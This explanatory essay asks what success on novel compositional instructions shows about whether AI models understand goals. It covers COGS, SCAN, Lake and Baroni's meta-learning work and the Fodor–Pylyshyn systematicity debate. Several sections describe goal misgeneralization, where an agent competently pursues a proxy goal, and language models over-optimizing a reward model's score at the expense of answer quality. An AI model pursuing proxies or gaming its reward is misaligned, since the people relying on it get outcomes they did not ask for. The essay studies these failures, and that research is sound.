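# What success at novel compositional instructions shows about whether AI models understand goals

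## What a novel compositional instruction is, and what success could show

A compositional instruction is one whose meaning depends on its parts and how they combine. "Find the red ball" is a simple example. Suppose researchers train an agent, a program that observes its surroundings and acts in them, inside a simulated room. During training they ask it for red cups, blue balls and many other coloured objects, but never for a red ball. Then they ask for a red ball, and the agent goes straight to it. The agent may have learned what "red" and "ball" contribute to any instruction, or only how to handle familiar words in a familiar sentence pattern. It is also unclear whether the outcome named in the instruction guided the agent at all, or whether something else happened to lead it to the same spot.

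These uncertainties also apply outside toy rooms, because people now give AI systems goals in ordinary sentences, and developers cannot train a system on every sentence a user might type. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents that plan, browse the web and use a computer with little oversight to pursue goals that users often state in natural language.

Philosophers and linguists use the principle of compositionality to explain how people understand new sentences. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) says that under this principle, the meanings of the parts and how they are combined determine the meaning of the whole. Someone who knows the words and the grammar can therefore understand a sentence they have never seen before.

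For this agent, "red ball" is a held-out combination, meaning that its training included each part but never the two together. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) uses held-out combinations in a set of tests for an agent that moves about a grid of coloured shapes. One test asks the agent for a red square after training in which red things and squares were both common targets but red squares were never targets.

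Such a test is "out of distribution", meaning that it differs systematically from the training data. The distribution of a data set is the range of situations in it and how often each occurs. If the researchers had set aside a tenth of the episodes at random, each test episode would still be new to the agent, but it would come from the same distribution as the rest. Withholding every red ball makes the test distribution different. The scene can also be out of distribution when the sentence is not, for example when a familiar request is given in a room with unfamiliar walls or objects. Which words fit an object can also depend on the scene. Ruis and colleagues point out that the same bottle can be "the small bottle" or "the large bottle", depending on what is around it.

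### Three kinds of novelty

New combinations do not all demand the same thing of a learner.

| What is new | Training includes | The test |
|---|---|---|
| A new part in an old pattern | "Find the red cup"; one lesson on what a "dax" is | "Find the red dax" |
| Old parts in a new pairing | Many red cups, many blue balls | "Find the red ball" |
| A new pattern or a longer nesting | "Find the ball in the box" | "Find the ball in the box on the table" |

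Research on grammar usually distinguishes only the last row from the other two. COGS, a widely used test, asks a model to translate English sentences into logical formulas. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (Yao and Koller, 2022) sorts the COGS challenges into lexical and structural ones. In a lexical challenge, the sentence pattern is familiar and only the words change. For example, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and only as an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). In a structural challenge, the pattern itself is new. Training sentences may stack prepositional phrases two deep, as in "a ball in a bowl on the table", while test sentences stack them three to twelve deep. A pattern can also be new without being longer. In another COGS challenge, prepositional phrases attach only to objects in training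 ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") and only to subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). That case is useful because many models struggle with long outputs for separate reasons.

Yao and Koller call the lexical kind "smart template filling". That fairly describes the minimum the task requires, though a model with a complete grammar would also pass. An average score can hide failure on the structural kind. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), 18 of the 21 COGS categories are lexical and 3 are structural, so with equal weights a model that passed every lexical item and failed every structural one could still score about 86%. A later benchmark, SLOG, adds 17 structural categories to correct the imbalance.

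*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) draws finer distinctions. It separates recombining known parts and rules from productivity, which is handling sequences longer than any in training, and it treats robustness to synonyms as a further property. An agent that can follow "find the red ball" but not "locate the red ball" lacks robustness to synonyms.

### Rules or recombination

The rule reading is that a model succeeds on new combinations because it has learned general rules for combining words. It has the equivalent of the rule "a colour word narrows down the objects that the noun picks out", which holds for any colour and any noun. The recombination reading is that the model succeeds by putting familiar words into patterns it has already met. It has a well-practised routine for "find the [colour] [object]" and fills the gaps with the words in the new instruction.

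Success on "red ball" rules out rote memory, because a learner that only stored each training instruction with its correct response, like the lookup table Russin and colleagues use as a foil, would have no entry for it. Deciding between the two remaining readings is much harder, and the problem is older than modern AI. Russin and colleagues retell a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans about a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, which yield a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another might know a list of a hundred sentences, each with its own meaning. The two behave identically within the language. To tell them apart, Evans proposed introducing a new name in one sentence and seeing whether the speaker then understands it with the other nine predicates.

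That remedy exposes the list but not recombination, because a learner that swaps interchangeable parts will also pass. Ruis and colleagues describe a data-generating technique that makes such swaps. Given "the cat sang", "the wug sang" and "the cat danced", it infers that "the wug danced" is a likely sentence and "the sang danced" is not, because "cat" and "wug" have appeared in the same context. Similarly, "find the blue cup", "find the red cup" and "find the blue ball" lead to "find the red ball". Here, the coverage of the training data means the inputs that such swaps can produce. Swapping one word for another never makes a sentence nest more deeply, so the third row of the table is stronger evidence for rules.

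The blue cup is necessary in that example. If training contained only red cups and blue balls, "red" and "cup" would always occur together, and neither type of learner could tell from the data which word named the colour. A failure on the red ball would then reflect the training set rather than an inability to combine words.

*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) objects to the common inference that models have no rules if they fail on out-of-distribution sentences. The same models handle tens of thousands of unseen sentences from the training distribution, which needs explaining if they have only heuristics. If they do have rules, we still need to explain why the rules work for some new sentences and not for others.

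The answer may vary across tasks for the same model, because systematicity comes in degrees. Systematicity is the property that a mind or model able to handle some combinations can also handle structurally related ones. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made it a test for theories of mind in their 1988 attack on neural networks. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) draws on Robert Hadley's hierarchy, which ranks systematicity by how freely a learner can recombine its terms. The paper proposes to measure systematicity by the drop in accuracy between a base set of examples and the new combinations that the grammar allows. A model could show almost no drop for colours and nouns but a steep one for nested phrases. The rule reading would then describe the model well on the first task, and the recombination reading would describe it well on the second.

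### Working out a goal and acting on it

To say that a model understands a goal can mean that it works out which outcome an instruction asks for. This is interpretation. It can also mean that this outcome governs the model's choice of actions, and that is pursuit. The outcome that the instruction asks for is the specified goal. (A reward or a written principle can specify a goal as well.)

The red-ball agent could have only one of the two abilities, interpretation or pursuit. Suppose it can answer questions, and it picks the right object every time a researcher asks which one is the red ball. When the researcher tells it to find the red ball, however, it goes to the blue ball by the door, where thousands of training episodes ended. This agent can interpret the phrase but doesn't pursue the outcome it describes. Now suppose another version receives no sentence, only the ball's position when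 the researcher clicks on it on a map. It goes round furniture to reach the ball and changes course when the ball rolls away. This agent pursues the outcome but could not have worked it out from the words. In a mixed case, the agent takes "red ball" to mean any red object and keeps searching until it finds a red cup.

Writers on AI safety have long distinguished between understanding a goal and pursuing it, and they disagree about how reassuring it is that a system can interpret what people want. The essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes a 2017 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. According to the agenda, it is not enough for a system to be clever enough to figure out the intended goals; its makers must also build it to pursue them. The agenda compares this to how humans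 can learn what natural selection "intended" sex for and still see no reason to give up contraceptives.

The essay, by contrast, argues that GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, does what users intend and not merely what they literally say, so specifying human goals for a machine has turned out to be easier than MIRI expected. It does not claim that GPT-4 cares about those goals. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* similarly concedes that training on human text plausibly gives models concepts such as "helpfulness" and "honesty" very early, but adds that a model can know what these mean without being motivated by them. Both sides therefore agree that interpreting a goal is different from pursuing it. A model's fluent answers about what an instruction means are evidence only that it can interpret the goal.

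A model can pursue a goal, in the sense needed here, without having feelings or wishes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal in some setting if an observer can view that behaviour as performing the task well. This definition does not require an inner representation of the goal, or any desire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a more demanding kind of pursuit, in which a system consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to certain favoured outcomes. The first definition is easier to test, but the same behaviour often fits several goals. If every room in training held exactly one ball, and the instruction always named it, then the agent's record fits "go to the object named" and "go to the ball" equally well. An observer can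 distinguish these goals only by changing the circumstances, for instance by putting two balls in the room.

### How developers train a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. In pretraining, developers run it through billions or trillions of examples and adjust its internal connections whenever it predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a base model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was"; it supplies George W. Bush and then continues with loosely related text, including an executive order, a rule on plant breeders' rights and calendar facts about 2009. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller,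 chosen set of examples. To make a model follow instructions, developers train it on the same prediction task but use only questions or requests with good responses, and afterwards it answers and stops. Because pretraining takes in so much of the internet, nobody can easily certify that a given combination was kept out of the training data, whereas the designers of a simulated room can.

In reinforcement learning, a learner improves by trial and error. It observes a state, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward over time. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat switches at random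 at first, but after many episodes it settles on heating when the room is cold. The red-ball agent might receive a reward of 1 for touching the object named in the instruction.

For most of what people want from a language model there is no such formula, and developers train a second model to supply the number. They collect human judgements about which of several responses is better, and fit a reward model that gives any response a score in line with those judgements. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards high scores. In the standard version that Lambert sets out, training maximises

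E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π, π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, averaged over many prompts and responses. D measures how far the current model π has moved from the model π₀ at the start of this stage, and a larger β holds it closer. The penalty is there because the score is only a stand-in for human preference, and a model that chases it too hard ends up with high scores and poor answers.

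### Proxies and two kinds of failure

That score is an example of a proxy, a feature or outcome that coincided with the specified goal in training but may not coincide with it in other situations. Proxies arise in two ways. The reward may be wrong, as when a reward model gives long answers higher scores. Or the reward may be correct, but the learner may still come to pursue something that coincided with it, such as "go to the ball" when every training room held only one ball.

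The agent could fail to reach the red ball in a new room in two ways. If it bumps into a wall and stays there, its skills have broken down, which is a capability failure. If it steers between the tables and stops at the red cup, its skills are intact but directed at the wrong object. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) named this second outcome goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its capabilities out of distribution but pursues a goal other than the one that training rewarded. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could do the task after a little extra tuning. The agent would meet this condition if a handful of demonstrations were enough to get it to go to the red ball.

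The main reason to distinguish the two failures is that they have different remedies. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world works. A better world model should reduce the agent's capability failures, but if its goal is wrong, the same improvement can make matters worse because the agent plans more competently towards that goal.

In practice this distinction is often hard to draw. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that in real settings a wrong goal may itself lead to incompetent behaviour, so that an observer sees only a system that does not work. The agent at the red cup is also ambiguous because it may have misread "red ball", or it may have read the phrase correctly and gone where training had most often sent it. Its path across the room would look the same in both cases, so the researchers would need a separate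 check, such as asking the agent to point out the red ball.

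## The systematicity argument and the replies to it

Philosophers and psychologists argued about rules in the human mind well before anyone could study the question in AI models. In the 1980s many of them took up connectionism, the programme of modelling thought with neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked it in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) and defended an older "classical" view that the mind works on symbols much as a conventional computer does.

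Both camps held that minds contain representations, which are states that stand for things in the world, but they disagreed about whether those states have parts. On the classical view, the thought that John loves Mary contains symbols for John, Mary and loving, and their arrangement determines who loves whom. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, a single node (one unit or a group of units) stands for the whole thought. Its links to other nodes grow stronger or weaker depending on the statistics of the network's experience.

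### The argument step by step

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and the same goes for countless other pairs of thoughts.
2. The pattern is too regular to be a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. If thoughts have parts, and a mind can put the same parts together in different ways, the pattern follows.
4. If a network represents each thought as an unstructured whole, the pattern does not follow. The network may have both thoughts, but it could just as well have only one.
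5. The better explanation is that thoughts have parts, so the mind, at the level of thought, is not a connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the claim about pairs by comparing native speakers with people who learn from a phrase book. Someone who has memorised only one line might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers who can say one can always say the other. Since understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that thought has the same regularity as language. They expect to find it in animals too, and would be surprised if many animals could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

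Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, interprets the claim as one about dependence, meaning that a person would not have one capacity without the other. The claim does not apply to every pair of thoughts, since someone may be able to think that John loves John without having a concept of Mary. Aizawa describes a very simple mind that lacks this dependence. It has four unstructured symbols: ♦ means that John loves John, ♥ that John loves Mary, ♣ that Mary loves John and ♠ that Mary loves Mary. This mind can have all four thoughts, but losing ♥ would not mean losing ♣. A mind that builds thoughts from parts could lose the thought that John loves Mary only by losing one of the parts or the means of combining them, and it would then also lose the thought that Mary loves John.

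A connectionist could promise to build only networks that have both nodes or neither. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this promise explains nothing unless a mechanism enforces it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) concede in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that classical systems can have gaps too. A designer could write a grammar that allows only the symbol *a* in the first slot of a relation and only *b* and *c* in the others, but the grammar would be simpler without that restriction. Goodale and Mascarenhas therefore claim only that symbol systems are systematic "by default", not that they must be.

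None of this requires a mind to store its rules as written statements. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a classical machine can have its whole program built into its wiring, and that only the symbols it works on must be explicit. On the rule reading, an AI model could likewise apply a general rule about colour words without containing a statement of that rule.

### The dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could behave systematically. The circuits of the VAX, a common computer of the time, formed a network of simple units that passed activation to one another, but the VAX handled representations as an ordinary symbol-processing machine. A brain could likewise be a network of neurons that runs a symbol system.

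This gave connectionists two unwelcome options. Their networks could lack structured symbols and fail to explain systematicity, or they could have structured symbols, and processes that responded to the structure, and be merely an implementation of the classical theory, not an alternative to it. According to *Systematicity redux*, a successful reply has to explain the systematicity of thought without implementing a "language of thought", the classicists' name for a mental code with its own grammar.

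The objection that a network merely implements a symbol system is more serious for a theory of psychology than for an AI model. If a trained network turned out to run a symbol system, the rule reading would be true of it, and it wouldn't matter to people relying on the network that the idea was old.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered a compromise in which representations have parts, but the mind moves from one representation to the next by association, based on which ones have occurred together in the past. They thought this could not explain reasoning, because association does not depend on the representations' structure. The recombination reading closely resembles this compromise, because a learner that swaps familiar words has to tell them apart but relies on which words appeared together in its training data.

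### Smolensky's distributed constituents

The most developed reply came from a connectionist, Smolensky. His paper *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* showed how a network can represent a structured thought without setting aside separate units for any of its parts. The method assigns one list of numbers to each thing (a "filler") and another to each role it can play. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. It then adds together the results for all the bound pairs to represent the whole thought.

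In a simple invented example, John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the role of lover is (0.6, 0.8), and the role of loved one is (0.8, −0.6). The example leaves out the verb, which would also have a role.

John as lover: (1 × 0.6, 1 × 0.8, 2 × 0.6, 2 × 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6)

Mary as loved one: (3 × 0.8, 3 × −0.6, 1 × 0.8, 1 × −0.6) = (2.4, −1.8, 0.8, −0.6)

Sum: (3, −1, 2, 1)

Four units with these activity levels represent the thought that John loves Mary, and none of the four stands for John. The network can still recover who does the loving by multiplying each half of the sum by the code for lover, number by number, and adding the products: 3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1, and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The result, (1, 2), is John's code. The recovery is exact because the two role codes are at right angles and have length one. If Mary loves John instead, the same codes produce a different pattern,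 (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4).

Networks can therefore have constituents, spread over many units. But according to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Smolensky granted part of the classicists' case. He accepted that systematicity comes almost automatically in symbol systems but takes considerable ingenuity to produce in a network.

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) gave the classicists' reply in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. When a classical machine holds a complex symbol, the simpler symbols that make it up are physically present and can affect what happens next. In Smolensky's network only the sum is present, and (3, −1, 2, 1) does not contain John's code as a part. Fodor and McLaughlin also required that systematicity follow from the theory as a matter of law, so showing that a systematic network can be built is not enough. Hadley observed that if their analysis is right, probably no connectionist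 system of the time would do any better than Smolensky's.

The exchange went on for years. Guarini's *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* defended Smolensky's method as a way to account for systematic representation without implementing a classical system. In a later version of the method, the vectors encoded classical tree structures, but Fodor (1997) still rejected the solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*.

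The objection about causes seems the weaker of the two. A network that can recover John's code with a few multiplications can make its next step depend on the result, and it is not obvious why a constituent needs more causal power than that. The objection about law is harder to answer, because Smolensky had to choose the role codes and the binding operation, and neither follows from the general properties of neural networks. Today's language models do not have this scheme built in, so if they use anything like it, they learned it in training.

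### How systematic people are

Other critics doubted that thought is systematic, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had taken as the fact to be explained. Aizawa mentions some who call it a myth, on the grounds that Fodor never documented it from the scientific literature, and others who offer counterexamples. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves admitted that it is uncertain how systematic natural languages are. Idioms are an obvious exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket".

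*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) adds experimental evidence that people often fall back on shortcuts when they have to infer and combine new rules. Networks trained for such tasks match the resulting mixture of right and wrong answers better than purely symbolic models do. Knowledge of the world also interferes with logical judgements in both people and language models. Many people would accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, although it does not follow.

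Fodor answers, in a passage Aizawa quotes, that "just a little systematicity" is enough to cause trouble for a theory that allows for there being none, because the theory still has to explain why there is as much as there is. This seems right, so counterexamples alone cannot defeat the argument.

The classicists' other answer relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is the underlying ability, and performance is what someone does on a given occasion, which also depends on memory, attention and mood. Hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" on first hearing. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limited memory, not missing grammar, and note that people often do better with more time, more motivation or pencil and paper. Goodale and Mascarenhas suggest that someone might stumble over a sentence about Bill because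 of a bad experience with a man of that name.

But if a person who garbles a deeply nested sentence may still have the rule, a network that garbles it may have the rule too. Griffiths and colleagues apply this reasoning to at least some of the failures of networks on long inputs. The explanation needs to be tested in both cases, because otherwise it could excuse any failure. Giving people pencil and paper tests it, because this relieves memory without teaching any grammar. A comparable test for a network would be to give it more room to work, with no further training, and check whether the errors go away.

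### What training can supply

A third group of critics accepts that network architecture does not guarantee systematicity and appeals to learning instead. By the mid-1990s, supporters of a number of trained networks had offered them as answers to the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several of them and says it was generally unclear whether they answered it.

Griffiths and colleagues give the modern reply to the systematicity argument. They concede that new architectures alone did not solve the problem, since a network can train on perfectly systematic data and still generalize unsystematically. Practice at generalizing helps, especially meta-learning, in which a network trains on a long series of small tasks that each require it to combine known parts in new ways. Large language models also learn from enormous amounts of text and computer code, which are written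 in systematic languages.

Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that a record of success does not explain systematicity. They imagine a population of minds whose language has exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest way to store such a small language is as a list, and a mind with the full list would make no mistakes. But the list does not explain why every mind in the population should have all four sentences, when a list of three is just as possible. In their view, the systematicity of a trained network is also unexplained unless someone can say why training had to produce it.

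How damaging this is depends on what needs explaining. Training is an incomplete explanation of human systematicity, because the text that makes a language model systematic came from people who were already systematic. If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that animals are systematic too, systematicity cannot have begun with language. A user of a particular AI model has the narrower question of why that model is systematic, and "it practised on millions of combinations" is a reasonable answer. But that answer covers only conditions similar to the practice, whereas a guarantee from the architecture would have extended to unfamiliar ones.

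### Behaviour and representation

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "systematicity" for two different properties. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them. A system is behaviourally systematic if it responds correctly across related combinations. It is representationally systematic if its internal states have reusable parts that its processing works on. Most tests of AI models measure behaviour, although Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations.

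Vegner and colleagues recommend grading behaviour with the scheme Hadley published in 1994, which compares a word's positions in training with its positions in the test.

| Grade | What the learner can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | New combinations in which every word keeps to a position it has occupied before | Training has "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim"; the test is "Mary loves John" |
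| Quasi | The same, with one clause inside another, if both clauses have familiar structures | Training adds "John knows that Jim loves Mary"; the test is "Jim knows that Mary loves John" |
| Strong | Words in positions that they never occupied in training, inside embedded clauses as well | Training has "hedgehog" only as a subject; the test has it as an object |

By this standard, "find the red ball" tests weak systematicity if "red" and "ball" have each appeared in the same places in other instructions. Vegner and colleagues consider the strong grade the closest to human ability, and they place all the COGS challenges there, including the hedgehog. Yao and Koller call the hedgehog kind "smart template filling". The two verdicts are compatible because Hadley's grades depend on whether the word is in a new position, while Yao and Koller look at whether the sentence pattern is new. A learner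 that has seen "cat" as both subject and object, and "hedgehog" in the same subject positions as "cat", can pass by putting "hedgehog" where "cat" appeared as object. So even the strong grade does not always exclude the recombination reading.

Scores on these tests are at most indirect evidence about representations. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field by Millière and Buckner (2026), describes performance as defeasible evidence for competence, meaning evidence that further facts can overturn. Its strength depends on whether a system can pass the test without that competence. Vegner and colleagues give an example from animal research, in which psychologists used a matching task to test whether animals grasp "same" and "different". Some animals solved it by responding to how much variety a set of items contained, without comparing the items.

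If a model passes a test without this loophole, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that its representations are systematic. Vegner and colleagues want researchers to confirm this by examining the model's internal workings, and say that a model that passed without systematic representations would overcome the 1988 challenge. A model that fails such a test may lack systematic representations, or it may have them and not use them. Developmental psychologists face the same problem with infants, who may know that a hidden toy still exists but not reach for it. In one experiment that Vegner and colleagues review, researchers could read the relevant variables from a network's activity, but the network did not use them on new combinations.

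### Where the debate stands

Goodale and Mascarenhas hold the current form of the classicist position. They conclude that neural networks without special built-in constraints neither behave systematically nor explain how systematicity could be a basic property of minds. In their experiments, a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained by meta-learning failed on small variations of problems it could solve. This is good evidence that the network had not met the challenge, but much weaker evidence about how neural networks in general behave, since they include language models that are far larger and more broadly trained.

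Lake is also one of the five cognitive scientists who wrote *Whither symbols*, which takes almost the opposite view. Griffiths and colleagues argue that the behaviour researchers once took as proof of symbols in the human mind no longer proves they are there, because neural networks now produce it too. They still use symbols to describe the problem that a mind has to solve, such as which sentences follow from which. But they think the processes that solve it may be closer to those of a neural network, which approximates the symbolic ideal without reproducing it exactly. They acknowledge that a change in capitalization or tone can still alter a language model's response to a dangerous request, but they think the gap between networks and people is smaller than ever.

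Both camps agree that systematic behaviour is not enough to establish what produces it. Griffiths and colleagues argue this about people, and Goodale and Mascarenhas about networks.

Millière and Buckner take neither side. They trace the dispute over Lake and Baroni's network to disagreement about whether it should match the guaranteed competence of an ideal symbol system or the more uneven performance of real people. They also report growing evidence that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can learn systematic computations over representations with a hidden compositional structure. They say it is still debated whether this amounts to a classical symbol system. Vegner and colleagues are more cautious and call the evidence for systematic representations in transformers mixed.

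### Thoughts and goals

The debate is about which thoughts a system can have, and it leaves open which outcomes the system will try to bring about. An agent with systematic representations that can represent a pencil on a bed can also represent a bed on a pencil, but it would be strange for the agent to try to achieve both. Similarly, people who can think that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John may hope for only one of these, or for neither.

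Systematic representations matter for interpretation. If the red-ball agent has usable representations of "red" and "ball", it has much of what it needs to work out the request. But it can represent the blue ball by the door equally well, and nothing in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument favours one ball over the other as a destination.

Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss goals briefly in a footnote. Smolensky had suggested that a river falls short of being a cognitive system only because it can achieve so few goals in so few circumstances. They replied that anyone can credit a river with plenty of goals, such as reaching the sea, getting halfway there, and then getting half of the remaining way. They say people differ from rivers because people have states that represent goals and help to cause what they do. This standard is stricter than the one Shah and colleagues use, which is based only on behaviour.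 To meet it, researchers would have to show that the agent's representation of the red ball helps to determine where the agent goes.

Even then, other causes could determine what the agent does. Fodor and Pylyshyn regard behaviour as the joint product of several causes, of which symbol handling is only one, so an agent could represent "red ball" perfectly and still turn towards the door out of habit. A system can also pursue a goal without systematic thought, at least by the standard of Shah and colleagues. Lambert's thermostat, for example, holds its target temperature but has nothing to recombine.

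## Networks trained on invented grammars

Researchers who train a network on an invented language know exactly which combinations of words it has seen in training. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a widely used test of this kind. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. The network only writes the names of the actions and nothing performs them, so SCAN tests whether a network can interpret commands, not whether it pursues goals.

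Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, on part of SCAN and tested them on the rest. The results depended heavily on which commands they held back.

| Commands held back | Best accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All that need 24 or more actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

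In the two verb tests, training included the held-back verb on its own and every combination of the other verbs. A person who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" should have no trouble with "jump twice", but the networks almost always failed. Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that a network, unlike a person, could have one ability without a structurally related one, so the result seemed to support them.

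The networks did better with "turn left" because their training also included its action, LTURN, in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left". JUMP occurred only in the answer to "jump". In one network's internal coding, "run" was close to "look" and "walk", while "jump" was not close to any other command. A follow-up with the same commands, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), confirmed Lake and Baroni's conclusions. Even a network that did well with "turn left" made strange errors, such as handling "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

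When Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump" to the training, accuracy on the others rose gradually, from 38.3% with 8 added combinations to 88.4% with 32. A learned rule would have worked for all of the other combinations or for none. They concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules from data, though they conceded that seeing "jump" only on its own may be too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They suggested "learning to learn", or meta-learning, as one remedy.

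### Practice on many small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried this remedy in a method they called meta-learning for compositionality. Each practice task is a tiny language, and the words change their meanings from one language to the next. The training works as follows:

1. A program generates a hidden grammar. Four words each stand for one colour, and three function words repeat or rearrange the colours of the words around them.
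2. The program uses the grammar to produce 14 study examples, each a phrase with its correct sequence of colours. It also produces 10 queries, which are new phrases in the same language.
3. The network receives one query and all 14 study examples as a single string, and it outputs a sequence of colours. It never receives the grammar.
4. The training procedure compares this output with the intended answer and adjusts the network's connections.
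5. The next episode brings a new grammar. There are 100,000 training episodes, and the network goes through them 50 times.
6. In the final test, the connections are frozen. The network has to work out a new language from the study examples alone.

"Dax" may mean red in one episode and "repeat three times" in another, so it is more useful for the network to learn a way of getting answers from examples than a fixed meaning for the word.

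Here is a shortened episode, with eight study examples, that uses the function rules from Lake and Baroni's test of human volunteers.

| Phrase | Colours |
|---|---|
| dax | RED |
| wif | GREEN |
| lug | BLUE |
| zup | YELLOW |
| dax fep | RED RED RED |
| wif blicket dax | GREEN RED GREEN |
| dax kiki lug | BLUE RED |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | BLUE GREEN RED GREEN |

"Fep" repeats the preceding colour three times. "Blicket" surrounds the colour on its right with two copies of the colour on its left. "Kiki" swaps everything on its left with everything on its right. The last example shows that "kiki" applies after the other function words. "Wif blicket dax" first gives GREEN RED GREEN, and "kiki" then puts BLUE in front of it.

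Suppose the query is "zup fep kiki lug". "Zup" has appeared only on its own, like "jump" in SCAN. "Zup fep" gives YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW, "lug" gives BLUE, and "kiki" swaps the order of the two, so the answer is BLUE YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW. A learner could get the three yellows by putting YELLOW where the example with "dax fep" has RED. It must then move them as a single block.

### The comparison with people

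Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 study examples and 10 queries in a language like this one. The examples stayed on the screen, and the volunteers had no earlier practice on similar languages. Exactly 80.7% of their answers were right. The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million adjustable connections. When Lake and Baroni drew its answers at random, in proportion to the probability it gave each one, 82.4% were right. When they took only its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs made no errors. On queries that needed longer answers than any in the study examples, people scored 72.5% and the network's randomly drawn answers scored 77.8%.

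The scores of 80.7% and 82.4% are close partly by design. In a fifth of the training queries, Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer with a typical human mistake, such as giving one colour for every word as if there were no function words. They chose that share to match human accuracy. The perfect score is better evidence of what practice can do, since the network reached it despite training on those mistakes.

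The method also overcame the earlier failure with "jump". Lake and Baroni made episodes from SCAN by shuffling the meanings of its words, and accuracy on the held-back combinations reached 99.78%, compared with less than 1% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. But the new method still failed on every item in SCAN's length test and in the three structural categories of COGS. Practice with changing word meanings had taught the network to use new words in familiar patterns, but not to handle new patterns.

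Lake and Baroni said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because a standard network could reach human-like systematicity if its training targeted that skill. They also said the method does not automatically handle forms of generalization that the network has not practised. A query may differ from the study examples in its own episode, but the episode as a whole has to resemble the training episodes. How much the high scores show therefore depends on how much the test episodes differed from the training episodes.

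### Three levels of evidence

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside for checking the network. None of these grammars occurred in training, but 179 of the 200 episodes used a set of three function rules that did, if one ignores which word has which meaning. Woydt and colleagues also found an episode in which the network kept confusing the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice". Only 41% of its randomly drawn answers in that episode were right.

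Several of the same researchers then ran a much larger study. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks for compositionality* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence that a network has learned rules of combination.

| Level | What researchers have to show |
|---|---|
| 1. Benchmark | The network scores well on new items of the same kind as its training |
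| 2. Behavioural | It keeps applying a rule when they systematically vary the structure of the phrases or of the rule |
| 3. Grammar | They can recover an explicit grammar from its internal workings, and this grammar accounts for its answers |

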